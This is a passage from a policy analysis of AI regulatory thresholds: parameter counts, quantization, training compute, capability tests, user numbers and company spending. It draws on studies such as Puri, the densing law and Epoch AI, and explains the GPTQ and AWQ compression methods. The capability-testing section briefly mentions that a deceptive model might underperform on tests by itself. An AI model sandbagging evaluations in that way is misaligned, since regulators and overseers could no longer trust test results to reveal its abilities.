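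DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows where a parameter count would help as a backup to a compute estimate. The six-operations rule puts the model's training compute at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure could be between 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25. Outsiders can't tell whether the model crosses the threshold, but they can check its count of 1.6 trillion parameters without DeepSeek's help.

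A backup test only works if lawmakers join it to the main test with "or". In May 2024, SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute, which widened the bill's reach. The final version replaced that alternative with a minimum training cost, joined by *and*, which could only narrow it. The parameter minimum in Executive Order 14110 also narrowed coverage. Recital 98 of the AI Act is closer to a real backup, because its figure can help bring a model under the rules but cannot exclude one.

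### What an unchanged count does not prove

These arguments show that a model stays in the same legal category after quantization, but not that the category contains the right models. An excellent four-bit copy and one ruined by careless rounding have the same parameter count as the original, so the count can't be used to tell them apart.

The count was a loose guide to capability before low-bit models became common. The Commission's own examples of small models show how far it can diverge even from training compute:

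| Model in the Commission's examples | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| C | 600 million | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| H | 1 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Model H has about a quarter of model A's parameters but took nearly nine times as much compute to train. Model C falls below the billion-parameter line in recital 98 but above the 10^23 FLOP line that the Commission derived from it. Such mismatches are one reason the Commission preferred compute, which combines the number of parameters with the amount of training data.

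A measure can also become useless while remaining precise and easy to check. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Nobody disputed how fast each computer was, but a given speed became a poorer guide to whether a computer was worth controlling. The same could happen to a parameter count that stays fixed while models improve.

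The legal argument also has a practical weakness, because a regulator can only follow a model through its versions if it knows which model a file came from. Most people who publish quantized models name the original, since that attracts users. Someone who wants to hide the origin could rename the file, and quantizing it already changes its hash. The parameter count and layer arrangement would narrow the search, but unrelated models can share a design. An investigator who has the original weights could compare the two files weight by weight, since even one-bit rounding usually preserves each weight's sign. Further training would weaken the match, and for a closed model the investigator would first need the developer's cooperation.

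The European Commission says it has a version of this problem even with known developers, because it may need non-public details of the training process to tell whether a release is a new model. It can now demand those details. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. But such a request is of little use when the file comes from an anonymous account.

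## The view that size no longer shows what a model can do or who can run it

Critics of size thresholds argue that a given parameter count no longer means what it did when lawmakers chose it, even if quantization leaves the count itself unchanged. Developers now train small models that match the large ones of a year or two earlier, and quantization lets people run those models on computers they already own. A rule aimed at large models therefore misses abilities that its drafters meant to cover, and a model's size is a poor guide to who can use it.

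The minimum of "tens of billions" of parameters in Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, shows how quickly this can happen. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which guessing would earn 25%. LG's EXAONE Deep, released in March 2025, scored 62.6% with 7.8 billion parameters. The order had been revoked by then, but its definition would have excluded the LG model on size alone.

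### A tenfold fall in size

Puri (2026) argues this view at length in *Small models, big threats*. Puri, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. The leaderboard scored each model on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, and Puri averaged the six scores. For each date, Puri took the models above a given average and found their 25th-percentile size, meaning that a quarter of them were that size or smaller. For models averaging above 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell at the four other cutoffs Puri checked, and on each test separately.

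There is reason for some caution about the exact figure. An average of 35% is a modest standard, since the best model on the leaderboard reached 52%. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the "past year" in Puri's January 2026 paper must have ended by about then. The percentile also depends on what people upload. If hobbyists submitted hundreds of variants of one good small model, the figure would drop without any improvement in how small models are trained. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests. But the direction of the trend is hard to doubt, because Meta's Llama models improved in every size class and the classes drew closer together at around 45%.

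Puri mainly criticizes compute thresholds and export controls on chips, not parameter counts. The paper calls models with fewer than 30 billion parameters "low-compute", and the EU's 10^25 FLOP test would miss almost all of them. Puri also simulated several kinds of online misuse and found that consumer-grade hardware could handle nearly all of them, assuming that models of this size are capable enough. The paper concludes that rules for large models leave "serious security holes" when it comes to small ones.

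Puri thinks lowering the thresholds would not fix this. The legitimate work Puri measured, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, needed more computing power than the misuse did. A limit low enough to stop the misuse would affect researchers and businesses first. Parameter thresholds have a similar problem. One set at one billion still covers most of the small models that worry Puri, but it also covers nearly every chatbot, so lawmakers need further tests, such as those in H.R. 8094, to pick out the models that matter.

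### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure ability per parameter directly. They compare each model with a family of reference models that they trained in a standard way. A model's effective parameter size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to score as well. Then

capability density = effective parameter size ÷ actual parameter count.

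A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. (Researchers who study quantization use a similar idea, the effective parameter count, but they compare a low-precision model with full-precision ones.)

To find the effective size, Xiao and colleagues first trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a curve for the error L on test answers:

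L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Next they used well-trained open models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts error into a test score. With D fixed at one trillion tokens, they could then work backward from a model's score to an error, and from that error to a value of N.

Across 29 open models released since 2023, the highest density to date doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters. The version of the study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and finds a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

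Doubling every 3.5 months means growth of about 10.8 times a year, which is very close to Puri's figure. The two results are not fully independent, because both rest on open models and overlapping tests. The densing law's reference models all have fewer than a billion parameters, so the effective size of any larger model is extrapolated well beyond the data. The law also tracks the densest model at each date, so it describes what the best developers can do with a given number of parameters, not what a typical model of that size can do.

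### What fits on one gaming card

Puri and Xiao's team measured how small a capable model can be. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far models that can run on a single gaming graphics card trail the best models of any kind. It worked out the largest model that would fit on NVIDIA's best consumer card, fitted a trend line to published scores for the top open models below that size, and compared that line with the one for the best models overall.

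The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning), and 6.3 months on an index that combines many tests. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. In its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI draws the policy conclusion that new frontier abilities will probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year".

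Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The LM Arena result fits that warning, since real users' varied questions are harder to prepare for than a fixed test. But the small models were catching up there too, gaining about 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

Quantization determines which models are in this comparison. Epoch AI set the limit at 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090, a card with 32 GB of memory that cost under $2,500. Forty billion parameters fit in 32 GB only at 6.4 bits each or fewer, and that leaves no room for anything else. Epoch AI sets aside 6.6 GiB for the KV cache, enough for about 8,000 tokens of text, and 2 GiB for other overhead. About 22.8 GB remains for the weights, which gives these limits:

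| Bits per weight | Largest model that fits |
|---|---|
| 16 | 11 billion parameters |
| 8 | 23 billion |
| 5.235 (the "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B) | 35 billion |
| 4.32 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 42 billion, rounded down to 40 |
| 1.128 (1-bit Bonsai) | 161 billion |

These limits are lower for models that reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens would raise the cache to about 15 GiB, which lowers the limit at 4.32 bits to roughly 25 billion parameters.

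Epoch AI's data also allow a rough estimate of how much quantization contributed. Of the models that would fit at 16 bits, LG's 7.8-billion-parameter model scored highest on GPQA-Diamond, with 62.6%, about level with OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024. At four bits, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 also fits, and its score of 74% is about level with OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Quantization therefore added about 11 points, or three months of frontier progress, and small models would have followed the frontier fairly closely without it. However, this is only one test, and Epoch AI took the scores from published results without running the four-bit copies. The comparison assumes that rounding the weights barely lowers scores, which is a safer assumption at four bits than at two.

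Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, included no repeat of the gaming-card study as of late November 2026. In the nearest update, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, up from three in its previous study. The scores used in the May study include Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model small enough for the card. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's combined index in February 2026, slightly below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier. Alibaba's own 397-billion-parameter model from the same month scored 146.1. The margins of error are wide enough that the two Alibaba models may be equally capable, although one is eleven times larger.

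### Better training and quantization have different effects

Puri's tenfold fall reflects better training, in a broad sense that includes better data and model designs, rather than quantization. Puri lists quantization among the causes of the trend and uses "model compression" for any spread of abilities into smaller systems. But Puri recorded every model's size at 16-bit precision. At a constant two bytes per parameter, size is the parameter count in other units, so quantizing a model would not move it on the chart.

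Better training can improve a model without making it larger. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a Qwen model of the same size, trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, that scored 62%. Neither parameter count nor bit-width explains the difference. Developers also train models for longer. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

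The densing law also separates the two causes, because density is calculated from the number of parameters, not bits. Rounding usually lowers the score a little, so a quantized model normally has slightly lower density than the original. Xiao and colleagues found that pruning and distillation usually lowered density too. Those methods produce a smaller model from a larger one, whereas DeepSeek improved a model without changing its size, so the two results don't conflict.

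Suppose that reaching a certain test score takes a model with 70 billion parameters today and one with 7 billion a year from now, and that conventional 4-bit quantization does not lower the score.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per weight | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB |
| Today's model, quantized | 70 billion | 5.235 | 46 GB |
| Next year's model | 7 billion | 16 | 14 GB |
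| Next year's model, quantized | 7 billion | 5.235 | 4.6 GB |

A threshold of 20 billion parameters covers both versions of today's model but neither version of next year's. A threshold of 50 GB covers only the first row. Better training therefore weakens both kinds of threshold. Quantization weakens only the storage threshold, but it also lets more people run the model. The 46 GB file still needs two gaming cards, down from at least five for the original, and the 4.6 GB file fits on an ordinary laptop.

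Quantizing a model from 16 bits to 1.125 shrinks its file about 14-fold and leaves almost nothing more to remove, but gains from training compound each year. If the tenfold trend continued, two years would bring a hundredfold fall. A legislature could allow for quantization once, when it drafts the rule, but would have to keep revising a parameter threshold to allow for better training.

### The reply that frontier models are still large

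Defenders of size thresholds can answer that the newest abilities still appear first in very large models. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Two years earlier, the leading open model was Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion. The largest open models thus grew about sevenfold while the size needed to reach any fixed score fell.

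For models as large as Kimi K3, size still shows something about who can run them. Even when quantized to 1.125 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 394 GB, so the weights alone would require 13 gaming cards with 32 GB of memory each.

However, the growth is in total parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 104 billion active parameters, about a quarter of the number Llama 3.1 used for each token, so a rule that counted active parameters would have shown a decrease.

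Size also remains a good guide to how many facts a model knows. Earlier research suggests that a model can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as when an obscure college opened. Li tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted scores better than the active count.

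Benjamin and Lawrence, who reran Li's analysis, found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, but the lack of progress over time survived every check they tried. They add that it doesn't refute the densing law, which was never meant to cover the recall of facts. (They also call the densing law paper "very suspect", without giving their reasons.)

Li's estimates of the size of closed models were much worse. An early version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence got 1.5 trillion after correcting the scoring and removing bad questions. They take the gap as a sign that the method is unreliable, not as evidence for the lower number. Leading closed models are probably large, but outsiders can't confirm how large they are.

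Li's result supports parameter thresholds only to the extent that the danger comes from what a model remembers. Regulators aren't worried about founding dates, which a small model can look up with a search engine. Obscure technical knowledge, for instance in biology, might matter more. Hacking depends heavily on reasoning and persistence, and the gap between large open models and closed ones is already short. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it had tested on cyber tasks, trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in earlier tests. GLM-5.2 is far too big for a gaming card, so a size threshold would still cover it. If hacking ability follows the pattern Epoch AI found on general tests, models small enough for one card could match a frontier model within about a year, and a threshold would have to fall by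 then to cover them.

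## The view that thresholds should measure something other than raw size

If a fixed parameter count covers less each year, lawmakers could instead measure a model's training compute, its abilities in tests, its number of users, or the spending of the company behind it. Quantizing a finished model leaves most of these measures unchanged, though each has its own problems. Lawmakers could also keep size as the measure but specify how bit-width is treated.

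### Training compute

For general-purpose models, the European Commission already looks at compute before parameters. Its 10^23 FLOP criterion applies to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. For an ordinary dense language model, the Commission uses the six-operations rule:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

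The formula shows why parameters and compute disagree for two of the Commission's example models:

- 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens: 6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP
- 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens: 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The smaller model has less than a sixth of the larger one's parameters but took 1.7 times as much compute to train, because its developer used eleven times as much text. Developers now make good small models partly by training them for longer, so training compute reflects some of the progress that a parameter count does not.

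The criterion is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose. The figure also depends on which models the Commission looked at. After a public consultation, the Commission changed the figure and dropped several reference models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, on the grounds that academic and non-profit groups had built them purely for research.

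### Counting low-precision operations

When a developer trains a model at low precision, a regulator has to decide what counts as an operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports the Commission's rule of counting every operation equally. It reports that a model trained with 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

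Each halving of precision typically lets a chip do twice as many operations per second. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore reach a compute threshold in about half the time, at about half the cost. If anything, a threshold that counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, is stricter on low-precision training.

It is unclear whether an operation on one-bit weights should count as much as one on 16-bit weights. For designs like BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with additions, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations actually performed. Based on energy use, they suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could then fall as low as 0.16. A 16-bit multiplication and addition together take 7.66 picojoules, about 38 times the 0.20 picojoules that the BitNet equivalent takes.

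Energy is a poor basis for this rule. BitNet still does an addition for each weight, and training still updates high-precision copies of the weights, so the number of operations falls by much less than a factor of 38. If a regulator accepted the factor of 0.16, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would count as only 2.6 × 10^23, and a developer could stay far below the systemic-risk threshold by choosing this design. Under the Commission's rule, an addition counts as much as a multiplication, which should prevent that.

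### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue in detail for using compute while conceding that it is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but none of these correlations is tight. They therefore want compute to be used mainly to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. Developers of models above the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs.

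Compute suits a first filter, which has to be easy to apply and available early. A cloud provider can also confirm it without seeing the model's design. Because cost rises with compute, a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and 10^26 about $70 million.

They also give a rough ranking of the alternatives, which includes these ratings:

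| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | High |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Medium |

A threshold based on parameter count tracks risk less well than one based on compute and is easier to evade, and it does no better on the other two criteria. A developer can change the count without changing the model's capability much, by pruning the network or adding experts.

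### Objections to compute thresholds

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) disputes the link between compute and risk and calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Hooker led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, whose *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents the argument to policymakers. Cleaner data, fine-tuning, tool use and better designs can improve a model with little or no extra training compute. A model's risk also depends on what its training data contains and where people use the model.

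Cohere's evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. Its own Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This is good evidence against a parameter threshold but weaker evidence against a compute threshold, because training a small model may still take a lot of compute.

*Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in Harvard's *JOLT Digest*, argues that a compute threshold will always cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It cites distillation and more efficient designs, such as Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. It also criticizes regulators for choosing different figures without explaining them. For example, a US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars certain investments in Chinese AI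 at 10^25 FLOP, while the Biden executive order used 10^26 for reporting.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that a developer might stop training just below the line and release a more error-prone model than it would otherwise have built. That seems unlikely at the frontier, where stopping early means falling behind competitors, but it is plausible for a company whose model would end up slightly over the line. They don't propose a replacement. They accept that a law needs a clear line, because a qualitative test with several parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them.

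Much of this criticism is compatible with Heim and Koessler's position. They reply to Hooker that a filter doesn't have to be precise, and that efficiency gains come gradually enough for regulators to adjust the threshold.

Whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold isn't obvious. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms help language models as much every nine months as doubling their training compute would. That is equivalent to increasing compute about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of parameters needed for a given score falls roughly tenfold a year. The estimates use different methods, but they suggest that a compute threshold goes out of date more slowly than a parameter threshold. Regulators would still have to lower the compute threshold to keep covering models of a given ability.

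A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, with reviews twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Regulators who want early warning of new abilities should probably follow that advice, but those more worried about known dangerous abilities becoming cheap to obtain should lower the threshold instead.

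Compute thresholds also don't account for what happens after training. Many models now answer better when they use more computation per question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing regimes base duties on training compute, and none bases them on inference, the computation used to run a model. The paper suggests that heavy inference could give a model trained with 10^24 FLOP an ability that would otherwise take 10^26, though this is an illustration rather than a measured result. Compression may widen the gap between training compute and ability, because a smaller file usually lets the same hardware do more inference.

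*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. The difficulty with thresholds of this kind, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, is that the result depends on how people use a model as well as on the model. The same weights could fall below the threshold in one company's product and above it in another's.

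### Tested capability

A regulator could instead test what a model can do. This is attractive for compressed models because a tester can examine the compressed copy itself. A four-bit version that still performs well would get a different result from one badly damaged by quantization.

The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP presumption already rests on a capability standard, which is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. When a provider notifies the European Commission, it can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training isn't finished. The provider bears the burden of proof and can't use safeguards as a ground for exemption. The Commission also expects the standard to rise as models improve, so a model that meets it today might not meet it later.

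Good capability tests are hard to design. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and that a failed test doesn't prove a model lacks an ability. A company can choose favorable tests or build a model to do badly on tests, and a deceptive model might underperform on its own. Testers also have to wait until the model is trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one.

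Anyone who has the weights can run a public benchmark, but tests for dangerous abilities often need specialists, and tests of closed models need the developer's cooperation. Testing every quantized copy of a popular model would take a lot of work. Heim and Koessler think minor variants of a tested model may not need new tests, and suggest retesting enhanced versions periodically. Most quantized copies would then keep the original's results, which is reasonable if rounding preserves ability and cautious if it reduces ability.

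### Number of users

User numbers reflect harm that grows with a model's reach. The EU's Digital Services Act uses them for online platforms, placing extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act and H.R. 8094 also include measures of reach. Heim and Koessler say that user numbers track the risk of accidents and, to some extent, misuse. User numbers are a weaker guide to the risk from a model that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, or one stolen before release. They are also unavailable until the model has users.

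Compressed open models make a threshold based on user numbers harder to apply. A company that runs a chatbot can count its users, and a regulator can audit the figure, but nobody can reliably count the people who run a 3.9 GB file on their own phones. Download counts are a rough substitute, since one person may download several versions while another passes a file on to friends. When outsiders publish their own quantized copies, a regulator also has to decide whether downloads of those copies count toward the original developer's total.

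### The developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make regulation depend on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they say a law could count spending on compute instead.

Part of their case is that model-based thresholds already miss important models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They also expect the definition of training compute to become harder to apply. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, and how to treat models that keep learning after release and small models whose efficient design came from a larger, regulated model.

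A law that covers companies can deal with risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a company might let a rival government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the leading companies to change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to update the threshold less often.

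Quantization doesn't change a company's research budget, so it doesn't affect whether a spending threshold covers that company. But once the company releases a model's weights, the threshold doesn't cover people who compress the model and pass it on, unless they also spend enough to meet it. It would also miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan count the exemption of small companies as an advantage. It may be one for frontier risks, but the evidence that small models catch up within about a year weakens the case for it.

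A regulator could check a company's spending through its accounts, although the company would have some freedom to decide which costs count as AI research. California's SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute threshold, placing extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Restating size itself

A legislature that wants to keep a size threshold could define size more carefully. Research on compression suggests three possible measures: parameters counted at a fixed reference precision, total weight bits, and effective parameter count. The AI Act, H.R. 8094 and SB 53 use none of them.

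The simplest alternative is to count parameters at a fixed reference precision, for example by treating every weight as 16 bits. Every version of Qwen3.6-27B would then count as 27 billion parameters, or 54 GB, however small the file is. Puri's study of small models listed sizes this way. Quantizing a model would not bring it under a storage threshold defined like this, and anyone with the weights could check the figure. But such a threshold measures the same thing as the raw parameter count, so it has the same weaknesses.

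The wording would matter a great deal. If a drafter instead defined "16-bit equivalents" as the number of bits in the file divided by 16, the one-bit version of the same model would count as 1.9 billion parameters.

That second calculation is a version of total weight bits, the number of parameters multiplied by the effective bits per weight. The table applies these definitions to some familiar models.

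| Model | Parameters at 16-bit reference | Total weight bits | Total weight bits ÷ 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 27 billion | 432 billion | 27 billion |
| Qwen3.6-27B, "4-bit" build | 27 billion | 141 billion | 8.8 billion |
| 1-bit Bonsai 27B | 27 billion | 30 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Phi-4-mini at 16 bits | 3.84 billion | 61 billion | 3.84 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b, as released | 116.83 billion | 522 billion | 33 billion |

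Total weight bits set an upper limit on how much information the weights can hold. If a model can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, a copy with 1.128 bits per weight can't hold that much. Researchers also use the measure to find which model performs best within a fixed memory budget. It would be most useful to a regulator concerned about how a file is moved or stored, as with the theft of weights.

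Total weight bits are the storage threshold in different units, so anyone can reduce them by quantizing. Outsiders can easily measure them from the file, but they can be a badly misleading measure of ability. Phi-4-mini has twice as many weight bits as 1-bit Bonsai, yet Bonsai keeps most of the test scores of a model with seven times as many parameters as Phi-4-mini. A sensible definition would count the bits in the smallest form from which software can recover the weights exactly, so that an unpacked copy doesn't count as a larger model.

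Effective parameter count is meant to account for the performance a model loses to rounding. It is the number of parameters a full-precision model would need to perform as well as the low-precision one. A four-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model would count as 25 billion if it performed like a full-precision model of that size, but as only 2 billion if it was rounded so badly that it performed like a 2-billion-parameter model. Researchers estimate the number by training models at different precisions and fitting a formula to their errors.

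The name could cause confusion, because Erben and colleagues use "effective" parameters to mean the parameter count divided by about 38, the energy ratio they apply to BitNet. A one-bit model with 27 billion parameters would then count as about 0.7 billion, however well it performed.

The performance-based version of effective parameter count would be hard to use in law, because the count depends on which full-precision models serve as the comparison, how long they were trained and which test the regulator chooses. Heim and Koessler discuss a similar measure, effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. They advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure performance and outsiders often lack the necessary access. They see it as more suitable for companies' internal policies. Effective parameter count has the same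 problems, and a developer could lower its count by making the model do badly on the chosen test. A regulator that could run those tests reliably might as well base the threshold on the results.

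## How much ability survives when a finished model is compressed

Shrinking a model to fit under a storage threshold is only worthwhile if the smaller model still works well. After post-training quantization, how well it works depends mostly on the number of bits per weight. At eight bits, models lose almost no ability. At four bits, good methods lower scores on question-answering tests by a point or two. At two bits, simple rounding ruins most models, while newer methods keep much of the original's score.

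### Perplexity

Researchers often judge a compressed model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts ordinary text. They give the model a passage and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The test is cheap because any text will do and nobody has to write questions or mark answers.

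### GPTQ: correcting errors with sample text

Simple rounding treats each weight separately. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, instead tried to preserve what each layer computes. If W is a layer's weight matrix and X holds the inputs that reach it when the model reads some sample text, GPTQ looks for a rounded matrix Ŵ that makes the squared difference between WX and ŴX as small as possible. It works as follows:

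1. Run 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, through the model and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Compute H = 2XXᵀ, a matrix that shows how strongly each pair of inputs varies together.
3. Round the first column of weights.
4. In each row, adjust the weights that are still unrounded to offset the error.
5. Repeat for the next column until every weight is rounded, then go on to the next part of the network, using inputs from the part already compressed.

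The adjustment in step 4 is

δ = −(w − ŵ) ÷ [H⁻¹]₍qq₎ × (column q of H⁻¹)

where w is the weight in position q, ŵ is its rounded value, and δ lists the changes to the remaining weights.

Suppose a row has two weights, 0.31 and 0.06, whose inputs are always equal, and each weight must be rounded to −0.40, −0.20, 0 or 0.20. Rounding them separately gives 0.20 and 0, which add up to 0.20 instead of 0.37. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.20 and adds the missing 0.11 to the second, making it 0.17, which rounds to 0.20. The total is now 0.40, so the error has fallen from 0.17 to 0.03. If the two inputs were uncorrelated, changing the second weight would not reduce the error, and GPTQ would not adjust it.

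An older method used the same correction but chose a separate rounding order for each row, which took far too long on large models. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order worked about as well, so all rows could share most of the calculation. They compressed OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, in about four hours on one GPU. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, changed as follows:

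| Bits per weight | Simple rounding | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 8.34 | 8.34 |
| 4 | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 | about 7,300 | 8.68 |
| 2, with a scale for every 128 weights | not reported | 9.58 |

Simple rounding to four bits left the model worse than an uncompressed one with 13 billion parameters, which had a perplexity of 10.13. Compressing it to four bits with GPTQ caused almost no loss. Smaller models degraded more. At three bits, GPTQ raised the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from 14.63 to 20.97.

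### AWQ: protecting the weights that matter most

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) observed in *AWQ* that a few weights matter far more than the rest. Rounding a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model to three bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits (a channel is the set of weights that multiply one particular input). Choosing the channels with the largest weights only lowered perplexity to 22.37, but choosing those with the largest inputs lowered it to 11.39, because even a small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a large input.

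Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so Lin and colleagues protect the important channels without storing them at higher precision. They multiply an important weight by a factor s before rounding and divide its input by s, which leaves the product unchanged except for rounding error. As long as the group's scale stays the same, this error shrinks by a factor of about s.

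For example, if the largest weight in a two-bit group is 0.40, the scale is 0.20 and a weight of 0.06 rounds to zero. Multiplied by four, the weight becomes 0.24 and rounds to 0.20. Dividing the input by four then makes it act like 0.05, close to the original. But a weight of 0.23 multiplied by four becomes 0.92, now the largest in the group, so the scale would have to rise to 0.46, which makes the rounding coarser for every other weight.

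AWQ searches for the scaling factors that change each layer's output least. On the OPT model, it reached a perplexity of 11.39, the same as keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits. Unlike GPTQ, it uses the sample text only to measure how large the inputs usually are, so it is less likely to overfit to that text.

### Vector quantization: storing weights in groups

GPTQ and AWQ store one small number per weight. Vector quantization replaces a group of weights with one entry from a learned list, called a codebook. If each entry contains eight weights and the codebook has 65,536 entries, the file stores a 16-bit index for every eight weights, or two bits per weight, plus the codebook.

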